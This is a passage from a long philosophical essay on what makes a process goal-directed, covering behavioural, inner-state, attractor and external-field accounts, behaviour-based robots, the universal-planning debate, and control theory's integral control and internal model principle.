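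We could also accept that the marble has a goal. Bedau objects that a faulty system would then be directed to the wrong goal. A broken thermostat that keeps a room at 35 degrees, for example, would have 35 degrees as its goal. But a defender of the behavioural view can accept that 35 degrees is its goal, and say that the thermostat is faulty because its function is still to keep the room at 20. The distinction between goals and functions helps less when a system fails to reach its goal.

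### Goals that are never reached

In 1963 the philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole with no mouse in it. The cat is surely trying to catch a mouse. But it does not reach this outcome by any path, and the feedback account of 1943 requires guiding signals from the mouse, which isn't there to send them. A similar problem arises with a salmon that swims back to a dried-up stream. Scheffler also noticed that the cat's crouch fits several goals equally well, so if no mouse ever comes, the behaviour alone does not determine whether the cat is trying to catch a mouse or a bird.

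The obvious repair is to define goal-directedness by what the animal would do under certain conditions. The cat would chase a mouse if one appeared, and the salmon would reach the stream if it still had water in it. Tugby points out that philosophers tried to define dispositions, such as the fragility of a glass that nobody ever drops, in the same way. They ran into counterexamples that match the ones critics had already raised about goals.

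In some of these cases, the test itself removes the goal. Suppose the cat is waiting for a mouse, but as soon as one appeared, the cat's owner would offer the cat salmon and it would lose interest in the mouse. The cat would not catch the mouse, even though it had been waiting for one. The philosopher David Lewis dealt with the equivalent problem for dispositions by requiring that the object keep the relevant inner properties until the test is over. For the cat, this means asking what it would do if its psychological state stayed the same. This is a large concession, because the behavioural view was supposed to avoid the need to mention such states.

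Lewis's repair also fails when the interference comes from outside. Suppose a hawk tries to kill its prey but only ever wounds it, because the hawk lives where strange shadows disorientate it. It would also wound its prey in every test, so we would have to conclude that wounding is its goal. Excluding such obstacles from the definition would not solve the problem, because nobody could list them all, and if an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the definition means only that the hawk would kill its prey unless something stopped it.

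The test also counts too many things as goals. Scheffler's cat, crouching at a mouse hole, would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, but it isn't crouching there to get cream. Defenders of the behavioural view can answer this objection better than critics allow, by asking what the crouching depends on as well as what it would lead to. If the cat walks away when someone plugs the hole, but takes no notice when someone puts the cream back in the fridge, then the crouching has to do with mice. Experiments like these narrow down the possible goals, though they won't exclude every alternative.

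Tugby suggests that we stop trying to define goal-directedness in other terms. Some philosophers now treat dispositions as real properties, directed at their effects whether or not the effects occur, and goal-directedness might be a property of this kind. The cat's goal-directedness would then explain what the cat would do, rather than consist in it. This gives the right answer about the empty mousehole, since a disposition can exist without its effect, as when a glass is fragile but never breaks. It is less clear how the view deals with the cream, because the cat is disposed all day to go after mice and also to go after cream, and we still need to know what makes only one of these dispositions active now.

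### Inner states

A cat can seek a mouse that isn't there if the goal is a state of the cat. The biologist Ernst Mayr proposed that a goal-directed process follows an evolved program that encodes its endpoint. By a program he mainly meant instructions in DNA, though he added that learning can modify the program in higher animals, and he called such programs open. A salmon migrating to a stream has its program before it sets off, so its future arrival doesn't have to cause the journey, and the program still exists if the stream has dried up. Mayr thought the essential feature of such processes is that a program starts them, and that negative feedback only makes them more precise.

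Nagel's counterexample was the knee reflex. An inherited mechanism makes the leg kick when a doctor taps the knee, but the kick doesn't seem to have a goal. The behavioural view can explain this, because the leg doesn't kick in some other way when someone holds it down. Nagel also objected that we recognise goal-directed processes without seeing any program, so our judgments must rest on something else. Okasha rightly rejects this argument. How we recognise that a process is goal-directed is a separate question from what makes it goal-directed, just as people could recognise water before they knew what it was made of.

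Okasha rejects Mayr's view for a different reason. Genes are involved in all the processes Mayr had in mind, but the genome is not a fixed set of instructions that starts them. Which genes are active often depends on environmental triggers, and calling the genes a program assumes that they matter more than the triggers.

The philosopher Andrew Woodfield argued that our core concept of a goal-directed action is one that someone performs because she wants something, and that we extend it to any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. His account can count behaviour at the empty mousehole as goal-directed, since people often want things that don't exist. It excludes the knee reflex, which involves nothing like a desire to kick. A tadpole's development into a frog, which Nagel considered a clear example of a goal-directed process, is harder for Woodfield to explain.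 Perhaps some part of the tadpole's genetic material corresponds to the adult form, but as Nagel said, it is not much like a desire or a belief.

Okasha thinks the best hope is to keep requiring an inner state, but one that can be less than wanting. A process would then be goal-directed if it arises partly from a state that represents the endpoint and helps explain how the process works. The representation need not be conscious, and it might serve as the target in a difference-engine. Okasha holds that some but not all goal-directed animal behaviour works this way.

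The tadpole is a problem here as well, because including it would mean saying that genes represent the frog, which is more controversial than saying that brains represent things. Simple devices are another difficulty, since Tugby finds it hard to see how they could literally contain representations. An inner state also doesn't automatically settle which of several goals a system has. If some state in the cat's brain responds to mice, it probably also responds to other small moving things, so we would still have to explain why it represents mice in particular. Those who believe in inner representations at least have more evidence to work with, such as what usually activates the state and what else the brain uses it for.

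Okasha cares about representation because he wants to know whether goal-directed processes form a natural kind, a class whose members share a nature, so that what we learn about one applies to others, as with samples of gold. But learning how a salamander regrows a leg tells us nothing about how a salmon finds its stream. He also doubts that persistence and plasticity unite the class, because people count as goal-directed even when they lack both, as when someone takes up a goal and drops it at the first setback. He concludes that a shared inner representation of the endpoint is the most promising candidate. If no such representation exists, or if it picks out the wrong processes, goal-directed processes are not a natural kind.

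That conclusion is reasonable, but he also says that we can defend goal-directedness as an objective feature of the world only if its instances share an inner mechanism. This doesn't follow. Spiders, sharks and pitcher plants are all objectively predators, even though understanding how one catches prey is little help in understanding the others. Goal-directedness could be like that. His argument is a good reason not to expect one explanation for every case, but a weaker reason to think that none of the cases is real.

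### Every behaviour maximises something

Another way to define goals by behaviour comes from decision theory. A system would have a goal if it acted so as to get the highest possible value of some utility function. Without further restrictions, this definition is empty. Call the complete history of what the system did and what happened to it *h*\*, and define the utility *U* of any possible history *h* as

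*U*(*h*) = 1 if *h* = *h*\*, and *U*(*h*) = 0 otherwise.

Any history of behaviour is consistent with maximising a utility function, because the function could rate that history above all others. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* presents this result, which AI researcher Rohin Shah had also discussed. It applies even to a stone that lies in a field and a robot that only twitches. So if only some behaviour is goal-directed, the fact that a system maximises some utility function can't show that its behaviour is goal-directed. Knowing what the system would do in other circumstances doesn't help, because a function could give a score of 1 to every history that the system would produce in any circumstances, and 0 to the rest.

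The trick works because the function ranks entire histories. Suppose we allow only functions that depend on what someone ends up with and that rank more money above less. A woman has an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to get the apple back. She now has the same apple and three fewer pennies, so she isn't maximising any function of this kind. The restriction lets the definition exclude some behaviour, but it rests on our assumptions about what she could care about. We could instead require the function to be much simpler than a list of everything the system did. That also excludes the trick, but we would then have to decide how simple the function must be.

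Nagel's definition avoids this emptiness because it involves disturbances. A stone reaches the outcome "the stone has done whatever it did" from every starting point, but nothing could have prevented that outcome, so the stone has no disturbances to overcome and shows no persistence. On the behavioural view, then, a goal must be something the system could fail to reach. The inner-state views already meet this requirement. A cat's inner description of a mouse in its paws may not match what happens, and no one supposes that a stone contains a description of its entire history.

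### Guidance from outside

Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock agree with Nagel that persistence and plasticity are what needs explaining, but they look for the explanation in the goal-directed thing's surroundings. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (2024), they argue that such a thing always moves inside a much larger "field" that guides it. A torpedo, for example, moves through the sound that spreads from a ship. Because the sound is everywhere the torpedo might go, it can correct the torpedo after any deviation, which explains persistence. The torpedo can also start from anywhere within the sound, which explains plasticity.

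One example is a dung beetle, which has to roll its ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line before other beetles steal it. Uneven ground keeps knocking it off course, so it steers by the Milky Way. Another is a watch that uses signals from a phone to correct itself wherever its owner takes it, unlike a mechanical watch, which stays slow if it runs slow.

This approach works best for embryos, which were a problem for Woodfield and Okasha. Each cell has a full set of genes, but these don't specify the cell's position in the body. Cells release substances that form gradients across large parts of the embryo. In a fruit fly embryo, such gradients guide the division of the body into segments and the position of the head and limbs, and nothing in the process has to represent an adult fly. The gradients are inside the embryo but outside the cells they guide, so it is misleading to ask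 whether the guidance is internal or external without saying to what.

McShea and Babcock accept that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed, since gravity guides it to the bottom, but only to a low degree. They measure the degree by the complexity of the arrangement. The ball is a single object in a single field, while the beetle contains many levels of smaller systems inside larger ones, and many such hierarchies side by side. This answers Nagel's complaint that the concept would no longer distinguish anything, because it still distinguishes higher degrees of goal-directedness from lower ones. But Bedau could add as many layers as he liked to his pendulum, and it is hard to believe that each one would bring it closer to having a goal.

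The explanation also doesn't account for why a system goes one way and not the other. A plant's shoots grow up and its roots grow down in the same gravitational field, so the field provides information about which way is down but doesn't determine which way each part grows. Similarly, sunlight indicates where the sun is, but only something in a sunflower can explain why it turns towards the light and not away from it. McShea and Babcock grant that mechanisms in the plant do the turning. They have shown that a system can get information about direction from its surroundings and doesn't have to store it. Whatever determines the goal is still in the system, though it could be as simple as how a sensor is connected to a stem.

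### Goals as attractors

Others who explain goal-directedness without inner representations use the mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes how a system's state changes over time. An attractor is a region of possible states that the system can enter but not leave, and that contains no smaller region of the same kind (Principia Cybernetica Web, *Attractors*). A pendulum's attractor is the state of rest at its lowest point. Heylighen (2022, *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*) identifies a goal with an attractor that is far from equilibrium, and argues that this explains plasticity and persistence as well as negative feedback.

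"Far from equilibrium" means that the state lasts only as long as energy keeps flowing through the system. This is true of a living body but not of a marble at the bottom of a bowl, so Heylighen can exclude the marble for a reason that Nagel did not have. But a circular current in a pan of heated water is also far from equilibrium. CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, which describes the work of Heylighen's research group, excludes such currents because a small drop in the temperature difference may destroy them. The group counts a system as goal-directed only if it maintains itself despite a range of disturbances. It holds that such a system does not need an inner representation of a goal, or even a nervous system. The boundary is unclear, because every organism also dies if its surroundings change enough, but the group can at least measure resilience in its simulations.

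Xabier Barandiaran and Tiago Rama, who also think of goals as attractors, point out a more basic problem in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. If a goal is just the state in which a system ends up, the system can never fail, because whatever state it ends up in was its goal. Since every animal eventually dies, death would be its ultimate goal. The utility function that gives 1 to whatever happened has the same defect. Barandiaran and Rama add that people reach goals and move on to others, while a system can't leave an ordinary attractor.

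One proposal is that goals are temporary attractors that form and dissolve as an agent acts. The analogy is a ball that rolls on an elastic sheet and changes the sheet's shape as it goes. In the analogy, the agent is whatever shapes the sheet, not the ball, and it can hold a particular hollow in place until the ball arrives, then let it disappear. Goals also serve other goals. In one example, a party guest who wants ginger ale in a particular glass looks in the fridge and the pantry, then tries a shop, and finally gets the drink from a café.

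Barandiaran and Rama hold that behaviour has a goal only if it begins in relation to that goal, the agent can compensate for disturbances or switch methods along the way, and the way the behaviour ends depends on whether the goal was met. If the guest fails to find any ginger ale, he has to try again or give up in a way that affects his other plans. A marble that stops halfway down a slope does neither. Their account therefore allows for failure without requiring an inner statement of success.

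Barandiaran and Rama also discuss cases where the goal object is missing. A migratory bird may fly to a breeding ground that climate change has ruined, and they say that the old location still attracts it. The breeding ground no longer offers what it used to, so whatever keeps the attractor there must lie largely in the bird, in what it inherited or learned on earlier journeys. If someone could send the bird somewhere else by changing only that part of it, the goal would be explicit. If the attractor came from many parts of the bird and its surroundings at once, the goal would be implicit. They say that goals need not be explicitly encoded, which leaves both possibilities open. Their disagreement with Okasha is therefore smaller than it looks, and partly a question for experiments.

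### Whether goals depend on the observer

Perhaps all these definitions fail because goal-directedness is not a real property of processes. Okasha suggests that we may project goals onto nature, and people now suggest the same about language models. Psychologists have found that from an early age people see purpose where there is none and prefer explanations based on purpose to mechanical ones. On this view, a firefly's mating display and a tadpole's growth have nothing in common except that both remind us of someone consciously pursuing a goal.

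One version of this idea makes a system's goals depend on our interest in them. Bedau has good objections to it. If it were true, there would have been no goals before there were people, and undiscovered organisms would have none now. A child who badly wanted a marble to return to the bottom of a bowl would also give the marble a goal. Okasha's version avoids these objections because it only explains why we class certain processes together. But it cannot apply to every goal, because if the firefly reminds us of a person aiming at something, some people must really aim at things. And even if we are biased towards seeing goals, the firefly may still have one of its own.

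The philosopher Daniel Dennett denied that there is a sharp line between really having a goal and behaving as if one had it. We take the intentional stance when we treat something as a rational agent and predict its behaviour from the beliefs and desires it ought to have. Someone playing chess against a computer, for example, does better to assume that it wants to win than to think about its circuits. For Dennett, the only sensible question about an animal or a machine is whether it is useful to study it this way. His view avoids the trivial utility function, which gives a score of 1 to the history that actually happens, because we can't use that function to predict anything if we can only write it afterwards.

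The biologist David McFarland went further and claimed that not even people have goals, apparently because he did not believe in mental representations at all. He thought natural selection had programmed us to believe that we have goals, and he called this belief a delusion. That seems inconsistent, since a delusion is itself a mental state that misrepresents the world. Okasha takes the more ordinary view that if inner representations cause much of what people do, the same is probably true of some other animals, given our common ancestry and similar nervous systems.

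Okasha replies to Dennett that there can be clear cases on both sides without a sharp line between them, as with day and night. He also replies that if there were an objective difference between having a goal and seeming in every respect to have one, no experiment could detect it, so the question is one for philosophers. This is true only if experiments cannot open the system. Two machines might behave identically in every such experiment although only one contains a setting that represents its target. An engineer who opened them could tell them apart by changing the setting. Dennett could still say that we gain nothing by calling only the first machine's goal real, but the engineer would know how to give a new goal to the first machine and not to the second.

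## Machines and animals that reach goals without stating them

Some robots of the late 1980s had no internal setting for their goal. Earlier robots kept a model of the room, searched it for a sequence of actions that would lead to a stated goal, and carried out the sequence. They tended to be slow and coped badly with surprises. Rodney Brooks and others at MIT began to build robots out of small modules instead. Each module connects a few sensors to a few motors and does one simple job, and all the modules run at the same time. Researchers call this approach behaviour-based robotics.

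In *Behavior-Based Artificial Intelligence*, Pattie Maes (1993) accepts that goals may be "emergent observable properties" of a machine. An observer can see such a goal in what the machine does, but no particular part of the machine holds it.

### A robot that follows walls

One example in Maes's *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents* is a robot by Maja Mataric that is steered by two modules. One turns the robot towards the wall when it is farther away than a threshold distance, and the other turns it away when it is closer than a second threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 60 and 40 centimetres and the robot always rolls forward. At 65 centimetres it turns towards the wall and at 35 it turns away, so it travels along the wall in a shallow zigzag. It follows the wall when the wall bends away, and it comes back if someone shoves it sideways. The robot shows both persistence and plasticity,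 yet neither module is responsible for following the wall.

Mataric's robot shows that a goal can arise from smaller targets that don't specify it, but not that a goal can arise without any targets. An engineer could make the robot stay further from the wall just by raising its two thresholds. The thresholds therefore hold a target distance, and each module compares a sensor reading with it, much as a thermostat does. Only the goal of following the wall has no state of its own, so an engineer would have to change the modules to make the robot drive down the middle of a corridor instead.

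Balkenius's *Natural Intelligence for Autonomous Agents* describes a simulated vehicle that finds the source of a smell without using a threshold. It has a smell sensor on each side at the front and a motor on each side, and each sensor speeds up the motor on the opposite side. If the smell is stronger on the left, the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings left, towards the source. It will find the source from many starting points, although nothing in it specifies a place or a value to reach. A wall in its path would block it, so Balkenius adds whiskers that make it follow walls.

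Larger systems can work the same way. Maes sketches a robot that patrols offices with separate modules for avoiding obstacles, going through doors and following walls. The modules are wired so that avoiding obstacles overrides going through doors, which in turn overrides following walls. The robot makes no plan, but someone watching it would think it was doing its rounds systematically. She also describes Enterprise, a system by Thomas Malone that shares out computing jobs among the machines in a network to keep the average running time low. A machine with a new job requests estimated finishing times from the others and sends the job to the one with the best estimate. No machine manages the average, and if a user withdraws one, the others carry on as before.

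Maes thinks such systems are robust because no single part is critical. But in complicated robots, she says, the wiring between modules turns into "spaghetti" that is hard to debug, and a robot with no central record of what it has tried can repeat a useless action forever.

### Choosing actions by activation and inhibition

In Maes's own networks, no component chooses what to do. Each module has a list of the conditions it needs, a list of the effects it should have, and a number called its activation. Sensors add activation to modules whose conditions hold, and goals add activation to modules whose effects would achieve them. A module that can't run yet passes activation to modules that would supply its missing conditions. Modules also inhibit others whose effects would interfere with them. A module runs when its conditions hold and it has enough activation.

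An artificial animal might be thirsty and some distance from water. Its thirst adds activation to the module for drinking, which can't run because no water is within reach. So activation flows back to the module for walking to water, which runs. Once the animal arrives, the drinking module can run, and as the thirst falls, activation from other needs takes over. The animal walked to the water to drink, but no part of the network contained the plan "walk, then drink".

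The network does store thirst as a separate number, though. Raising that number alone would send the animal to the water. The goals in Maes's networks are therefore explicit, and only the plan is implicit.

Plans and goals are easy to confuse because the researchers of this period mostly attacked plans. Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, argues that people get through ordinary activities by continually deciding afresh what to do, and that the order in their activity doesn't come from a representation of that order. He complains that Miller, Galanter and Pribram, who proposed the test-operate-test-exit loop, used the word "plan" so broadly that anything in human life could count as one. Even if he is right, a woman who improvises her way to the station may still have catching the train in mind.

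### The chess program and the spider

Dennett, who proposed the intentional stance, described a programmer's complaint that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board, yet no line of the program's code stated that aim. The program might, for example, have scored positions partly by how many squares its pieces attacked. A queen in the open attacks more squares than any other piece, so the program would bring it out early even if its programmer had never thought about when to move queens.

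Getting the queen out early is an implicit goal, if it is a goal at all, by the test of changing one thing alone, because the programmer could remove the tendency only by altering the scoring, which would also affect how the program moved its other pieces. Fodor replied that the example did not threaten his symbolic view of thinking, because a program need not state the rules it follows but must represent the things it applies them to, such as positions and moves. The program presumably also has code that detects checkmate. Dennett's example does show that a system with some explicit goals can have further tendencies that look like goals and that nobody will find by reading the code.

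The jumping spider *Portia* is a harder case. It hunts other spiders, often by taking a detour on which it loses sight of them. In experiments by Michael Tarsitano and his colleagues, a spider on a platform could see a lure that only one of two raised walkways reached. To get to either walkway, the spider had to climb down to where it could no longer see the lure. It usually chose the correct one, which might suggest that it had imagined both routes and compared them.

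Tarsitano and Richard Andrew recorded where the spiders looked before they set off, and the recordings suggested that a simple visual rule could select the route without a plan. The spider's gaze moves along horizontal edges near the lure and turns back when it reaches a gap. The spider therefore looks more and more at the unbroken route, then heads for it.

The rule explains how the spider picks a route, but not why it keeps going after it has climbed down. The spider must retain something from when it was looking until it reaches the walkway, even if only a direction to walk in. It might retain a representation of the prey, or only of the place to start climbing. An experimenter could swap the prey for a different kind during the detour and see whether the spider hesitates when it arrives. If it does, it had retained some information about its prey, and the simple rule is only part of the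 explanation.

### The steam governor

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the Watt governor, with its spinning arms and steam valve, to argue that a system can regulate itself without representing anything. He contrasted it with an imaginary computerised governor that would repeatedly measure the engine's speed, compare it with the required speed, calculate how far to move the valve, and move it. The computerised governor would need symbols for both speeds. In Watt's governor, the arms move the valve while the engine is still changing speed, with no sequence of measurements and calculations in between.

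An obvious reply is that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. If the arms have length *l* and the spindle turns at a steady rate ω, they settle at an angle θ from the vertical for which

cos θ = *g* / (*l*ω²),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Arms half a metre long settle at about 44 degrees when the spindle makes 50 turns a minute, at 60 degrees when it makes 60, and at 69 degrees when it makes 70. Someone who knew this could read the speed off the arms.

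Van Gelder objected that the formula holds only once the arms have settled, because they lag behind while the engine is speeding up or slowing down. More importantly, he argued, the angle and the speed affect each other at the same time. He thought "representation" was too simple a word for a relationship like this, and that equations describing how the two quantities change together explain everything the governor does.

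William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the arms does stand for the flywheel's speed, because of how the valve uses it. The flywheel's speed can't open or close a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to convert it into something that could. On this view, a state represents something if it stands in for that thing and another part of the system uses it for that reason. The angle can represent the speed even though it lags behind, just as a slow thermometer still represents the temperature when its reading is out of date. Bechtel's argument seems the better one, and one part of the governor can represent another even if equations describe the governor's motion.

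But this debate is about whether the governor represents the engine's actual speed. A goal would be the speed the engine is supposed to have, and the angle of the arms doesn't represent that. If anything does, it is the linkage between the arms and the valve, which determines how far the valve opens at each angle. If an engineer can make the engine run faster by turning a screw that changes the linkage's length, the goal is as explicit as the setting on a thermostat's dial. If the linkage is fixed, the goal is implicit. Even then the engine has no single target speed. A heavier load needs more steam, so the valve must stay further open. This requires the arms to hang lower, which they do only when the engine runs more slowly.

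### Markers

*Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) argues that animals and their organs commonly start and stop actions in response to markers, which are physical things that indicate an object or event that may call for action. For example, platelets are needed to form the clots that prevent dangerous blood loss after an injury, but they cannot detect an injury as such. They react to a sequence of three amino acids that repeats along collagen, a large protein that injuries expose. This sequence is much simpler to detect than injuries, which come in many forms.

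Animals end a meal in a similar way. The goal of feeding is to supply the tissues with nutrients, but these often take several hours to arrive. An animal that kept eating until its tissues had enough would eat far too much. Animals stop in response to earlier signals, which in mammals include several hormones and the stretching of the stomach.

Hill and colleagues say that markers also explain mistakes and mimicry. A clot can form on a fatty deposit in an artery because platelets meet the same amino acids there, even without an injury. Flies land on a Venus flytrap because it smells like food. Almost anything that reliably goes along with what matters can serve as a marker, so animals can learn new ones. If food often follows a neutral sound, the sound can become a marker for food.

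All of this is plausible, but it is weaker evidence against explicit goals than it may seem. Someone running for a train also relies on markers, such as a clock and a departure board, and can make a mistake if the clock is wrong. Any system that acts on its surroundings has to respond to signals, whether or not it also represents a goal. Hill and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They distinguish being goal-directed from having a goal, and want experiments to determine the mechanism in each case.

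Hill and colleagues' examples probably involve different mechanisms. In clotting, the marker triggers the response, and they think it unlikely that feedback about blood loss stops it, so clotting looks like a fixed reaction. Feeding could involve comparing how far the stomach has stretched with some limit. That would be a difference-reducing process whose target is a full stomach, even though the animal needs nourishment. Nest building is different because a nest is of no use until the bird finishes it. Hill and colleagues say that the bird has to work towards an internal standard, which is hard to reconcile with their own remark that simple rules, perhaps using local cues from the half-built nest, might be enough.

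### The cost of storing every reaction

The examples so far have been simple or have had explicit goals somewhere inside them. The main argument for explicit goals is that, without any, a versatile agent would need too many stored reactions.

Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed working out a robot's reactions in advance. A planning program starts from a goal condition and a description of the available actions, and produces a "universal plan" that specifies a suitable reaction for each situation it anticipates. The robot then only checks its situation and reacts. The goal is explicit while the program builds the plan, but the robot need not contain it.

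In its simplest form, a universal plan is a table with one row for each situation. If a situation consists of yes-or-no conditions, each added condition doubles the number of rows. Ten conditions give 1,024 rows, and 30 give more than a billion. A different goal usually calls for different reactions, so a robot needs another table of the same size for each goal.

Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, argued that a cleverer format would not help in general. He imagined replacing the table with a circuit of simple logic gates, each with two inputs, and compared the number of possible tables with the number of possible circuits. Suppose the robot has *n* yes-or-no sensors and only has to decide whether to act. It could respond to each of the 2ⁿ situations in two ways, so the number of possible tables is 2 multiplied by itself 2ⁿ times. The number of circuits with *g* gates is at most

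16ᵍ × (*g* + *n*)²ᵍ⁺¹,

because there are 16 kinds of gate, and each gate input, as well as the final output, can come from any gate or sensor. With 20 sensors, there aren't enough circuits to go round until *g* reaches about 31,000, and each further sensor nearly doubles this figure. (Ginsberg's own estimate, on the order of 2ⁿ gates, is higher, but the growth is still exponential.) Most tables therefore have no compact circuit.

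Ginsberg also doubted that a few sensors would be enough in real life. Schoppers had defended his plans with the example of a baby who moves the robot's blocks. Ginsberg replied that if a baby kept moving his first block while he fetched the second, he might carry both at once, or lock the baby in the bathroom. The sensible choice depends on whose baby it is and on many other things besides the positions of the blocks.

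Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, answered that Ginsberg's count is about arbitrary tables, and the tables a robot needs are not arbitrary. Ginsberg's reasoning would also make vision impossible, since a picture has a huge number of possible pixel combinations. But most of these combinations never occur, and many of the others call for the same response. The count also assumes that the robot reacts only to its present sensor readings, but a little memory can make the necessary circuit far smaller.

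Ginsberg had given the example of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", for which a universal plan would have to cover more than 362,880 situations. Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead to solve a generalised version of the problem, and showed it working with 45 blocks, which allow about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. Its central circuit has 152 gates. Blockhead copies a stack of blocks by moving a few markers (pointers to places in the image, not markers in Hill's sense). It puts one on the bottom block of the stack and another on a loose block with the same letter, clears away anything on top of the loose block, and adds that block to the new stack. Then it moves the first marker up one block and repeats these steps until the copy is complete. It doesn't need to distinguish most of the arrangements, because it doesn't matter which blocks are in the pile it clears away.

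This is a good answer to the claim that any reactive system would have to be enormous. But the 152 gates don't include the visual system, which does much of the processing. Chapman simulated it by giving it direct access to the positions of the blocks. And Blockhead does have a description of its goal, the stack it copies. If someone gives it a different stack, it builds a different word. The program repeatedly compares the original with what it has built so far, so it is much like one of Minsky's difference-engines, except that the description is on the table instead of inside the machine.

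Structure doesn't always help this much. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, proved that for planning problems in general, a universal plan can't be compact, fast to use and complete all at once, even in a weak sense of "complete", unless a widely held assumption in the theory of computation is false. Some problems are as easy as Blockhead's, but for others the agent has to use a slower plan, store a larger one or give up the guarantee of finding a solution.

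The disagreement was also narrower than it sounded. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, described universal plans as a way to save time by using more space, and rejected both extremes. Ginsberg never denied that preparing for likely situations is practical. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), he distinguished agents that store a reaction for every situation from agents that store only some reactions, mainly the results of earlier planning. The second kind can plan when it has no stored reaction for a situation, but it needs a stated goal to do so.

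### What it takes to change a goal

Maes says implicit goals are fixed, because changing them means reprogramming the agent. This is the main practical difference between implicit and explicit goals, and the designs she discusses handle it differently. In hand-built robots like Brooks's, the goal may exist only in the designer's mind. Leslie Kaelbling and Stanley Rosenschein let the designer state the goals formally, and a compiler turned them into a circuit. An agent can also learn from rewards which action is best in each situation, but what it learns applies only to the goals it had while learning.

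| Design | Where the goal is | What it takes to change the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built modules | In the designer's mind, if anywhere | Redesign the modules or their wiring |
| Compiled circuit | In the designer's specification | Edit the specification and compile a new circuit |
| Actions learned from rewards | In the rewards used for training | Train the agent again |
| Maes's network | In numbers that feed into the network | Change the numbers |

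Many systems gain nothing from being able to change their goal. Platelets never need to do anything except help to stop bleeding, and a goal that could be changed could also be changed by mistake. Fixed reactions are also fast, which helps when there is no time to plan.

Even several goals may require little machinery if they are known in advance. An animal that only ever needs food, water and sleep could have a set of reactions for each, plus something that selects one set at a time. Balkenius proposes an arrangement like this, in which eating and sleeping each have their own hierarchy of behaviours and a central mechanism lets only one of them take control. The state that selects eating is explicit in a minimal sense, since changing it alone changes what the animal does. But it only has to switch on the right reactions and doesn't have to describe food or eating.

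Explicit goals matter most when nobody can list the goals in advance. Suppose again that there are 20 yes-or-no conditions, and that a goal can require each one to be true, require it to be false, or leave it open. That allows about 3.5 billion goals. An agent with a separate table of 1,048,576 rows for each goal would need almost 3.7 quadrillion rows. A single table with the goal as another input would be just as large, because it would need a row for every combination of goal and situation.

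The saving comes from storing what each action does separately from the agent's goal. Whether the parent wanted a battery or a birthday cake, the General Problem Solver could use the fact that a telephone puts him in contact with a shop. An agent with this kind of knowledge can take on a new goal, although it has to spend time working out what to do. In a related point about evolution, the philosopher Armin Schulz argues that a few rules can replace many reflexes.

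Maes's networks are in between. The strength of each goal can change from moment to moment, and the same descriptions of actions serve all the goals, so the designer doesn't have to rebuild the network when a hungry animal becomes thirsty. But the designer has to describe in advance what each action needs and does, and if the description is wrong the agent will choose badly. The network's sensors give only yes-or-no readings, so the artificial animal can detect whether there is food nearby but not how good it is.

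## What control theory proves about the need for an inner mechanism

Some theorems in control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that deals with keeping quantities at chosen values, show that certain kinds of success are possible only for systems with a particular inner structure. Without such a theorem, success seems to reveal little about what is inside a system, since a robot that follows walls and a program that plans routes can both reach their destinations. How far the theorems support Minsky depends on the kind of success each one assumes and on whether the required structure includes a goal.

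### Three ways to heat a room

Suppose a room should stay at 20 degrees, and that each hour it loses 1 unit of heat for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. Its temperature stops changing when the heater supplies as much heat as the room loses. If the heater's power is *u*, the inside temperature is *T* and the outside temperature is *O*, this happens when

*u* = *T* − *O*.

When it is 0 degrees outside, a heater fixed at 20 units keeps the room at its target of 20 degrees. If the outside temperature falls to −10, the room settles where 20 = *T* + 10, which is 10 degrees, so the error is 10 degrees.

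A feedback controller measures the temperature, subtracts it from the set point to get the error, and uses the error to correct the heater. In the simplest version, the correction is proportional to the error. With a gain of 4, the heater supplies 4 units for each degree of error *e*. The room is then at 20 − *e*, so it settles when 4*e* = 20 − *e* − *O*, which gives

*e* = (20 − *O*) / 5.

The error is 4 degrees when it is 0 outside and 6 degrees when it is −10, so the cold spell now cools the room by only 2 degrees. But the room never reaches 20, and it couldn't stay there, because with no error the heater would be off. Raising the gain to 99 would reduce the errors to 0.2 and 0.3 degrees. An engineer could also add a constant 20 units to the correction, which would remove the error when it is 0 outside but leave an error of 2 degrees at −10.

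A third controller accumulates the error. Every hour it raises the heater's power by half the current error, and it keeps whatever it added before. Suppose the power starts at 20 units just after the outside temperature drops to −10, and that the room settles within each hour. The room is at 10 degrees, so the controller adds 5 units and the room warms to 15. It then adds 2.5 units, and the room warms to 17.5. The error halves every hour while the power approaches 30 units. The power stops changing only when the error is zero, so if the room settles at all, it settles at 20, whatever the size of the steps or the temperature outside.

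Engineers call this integral control, because the power is a running total, or integral, of past errors. It can fail if the corrections are too strong. If the controller added twice the error each hour, the room would swing between 10 and 30 degrees forever. With any stronger correction the swings would grow, as they did for the light-chasing machine in the 1943 paper about purpose. Many industrial controllers combine proportional and integral correction with a third kind that responds to how fast the error is changing. Only the integral part removes a lasting error completely (Quanta Magazine, 2019).

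### The internal model principle

Once the room is back at 20 degrees, the running total stands at 30 units, the amount needed to make up for −10 outside. The controller has no outdoor thermometer, but someone who read its total could work out the outside temperature. The total also stays constant while the error is zero, just as the outside temperature does. In this sense the controller contains a model of the disturbance.

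Wonham and Francis (1976) proved in *The internal model principle of control theory* that a controller needs such a model under certain conditions. The best-known form of the theorem covers linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes and add up. The controller must eventually cancel every disturbance in a given class completely, even if the properties of the thing it controls change somewhat. Any controller that does this has to respond to the error and contain a part that can itself generate every disturbance in the class.

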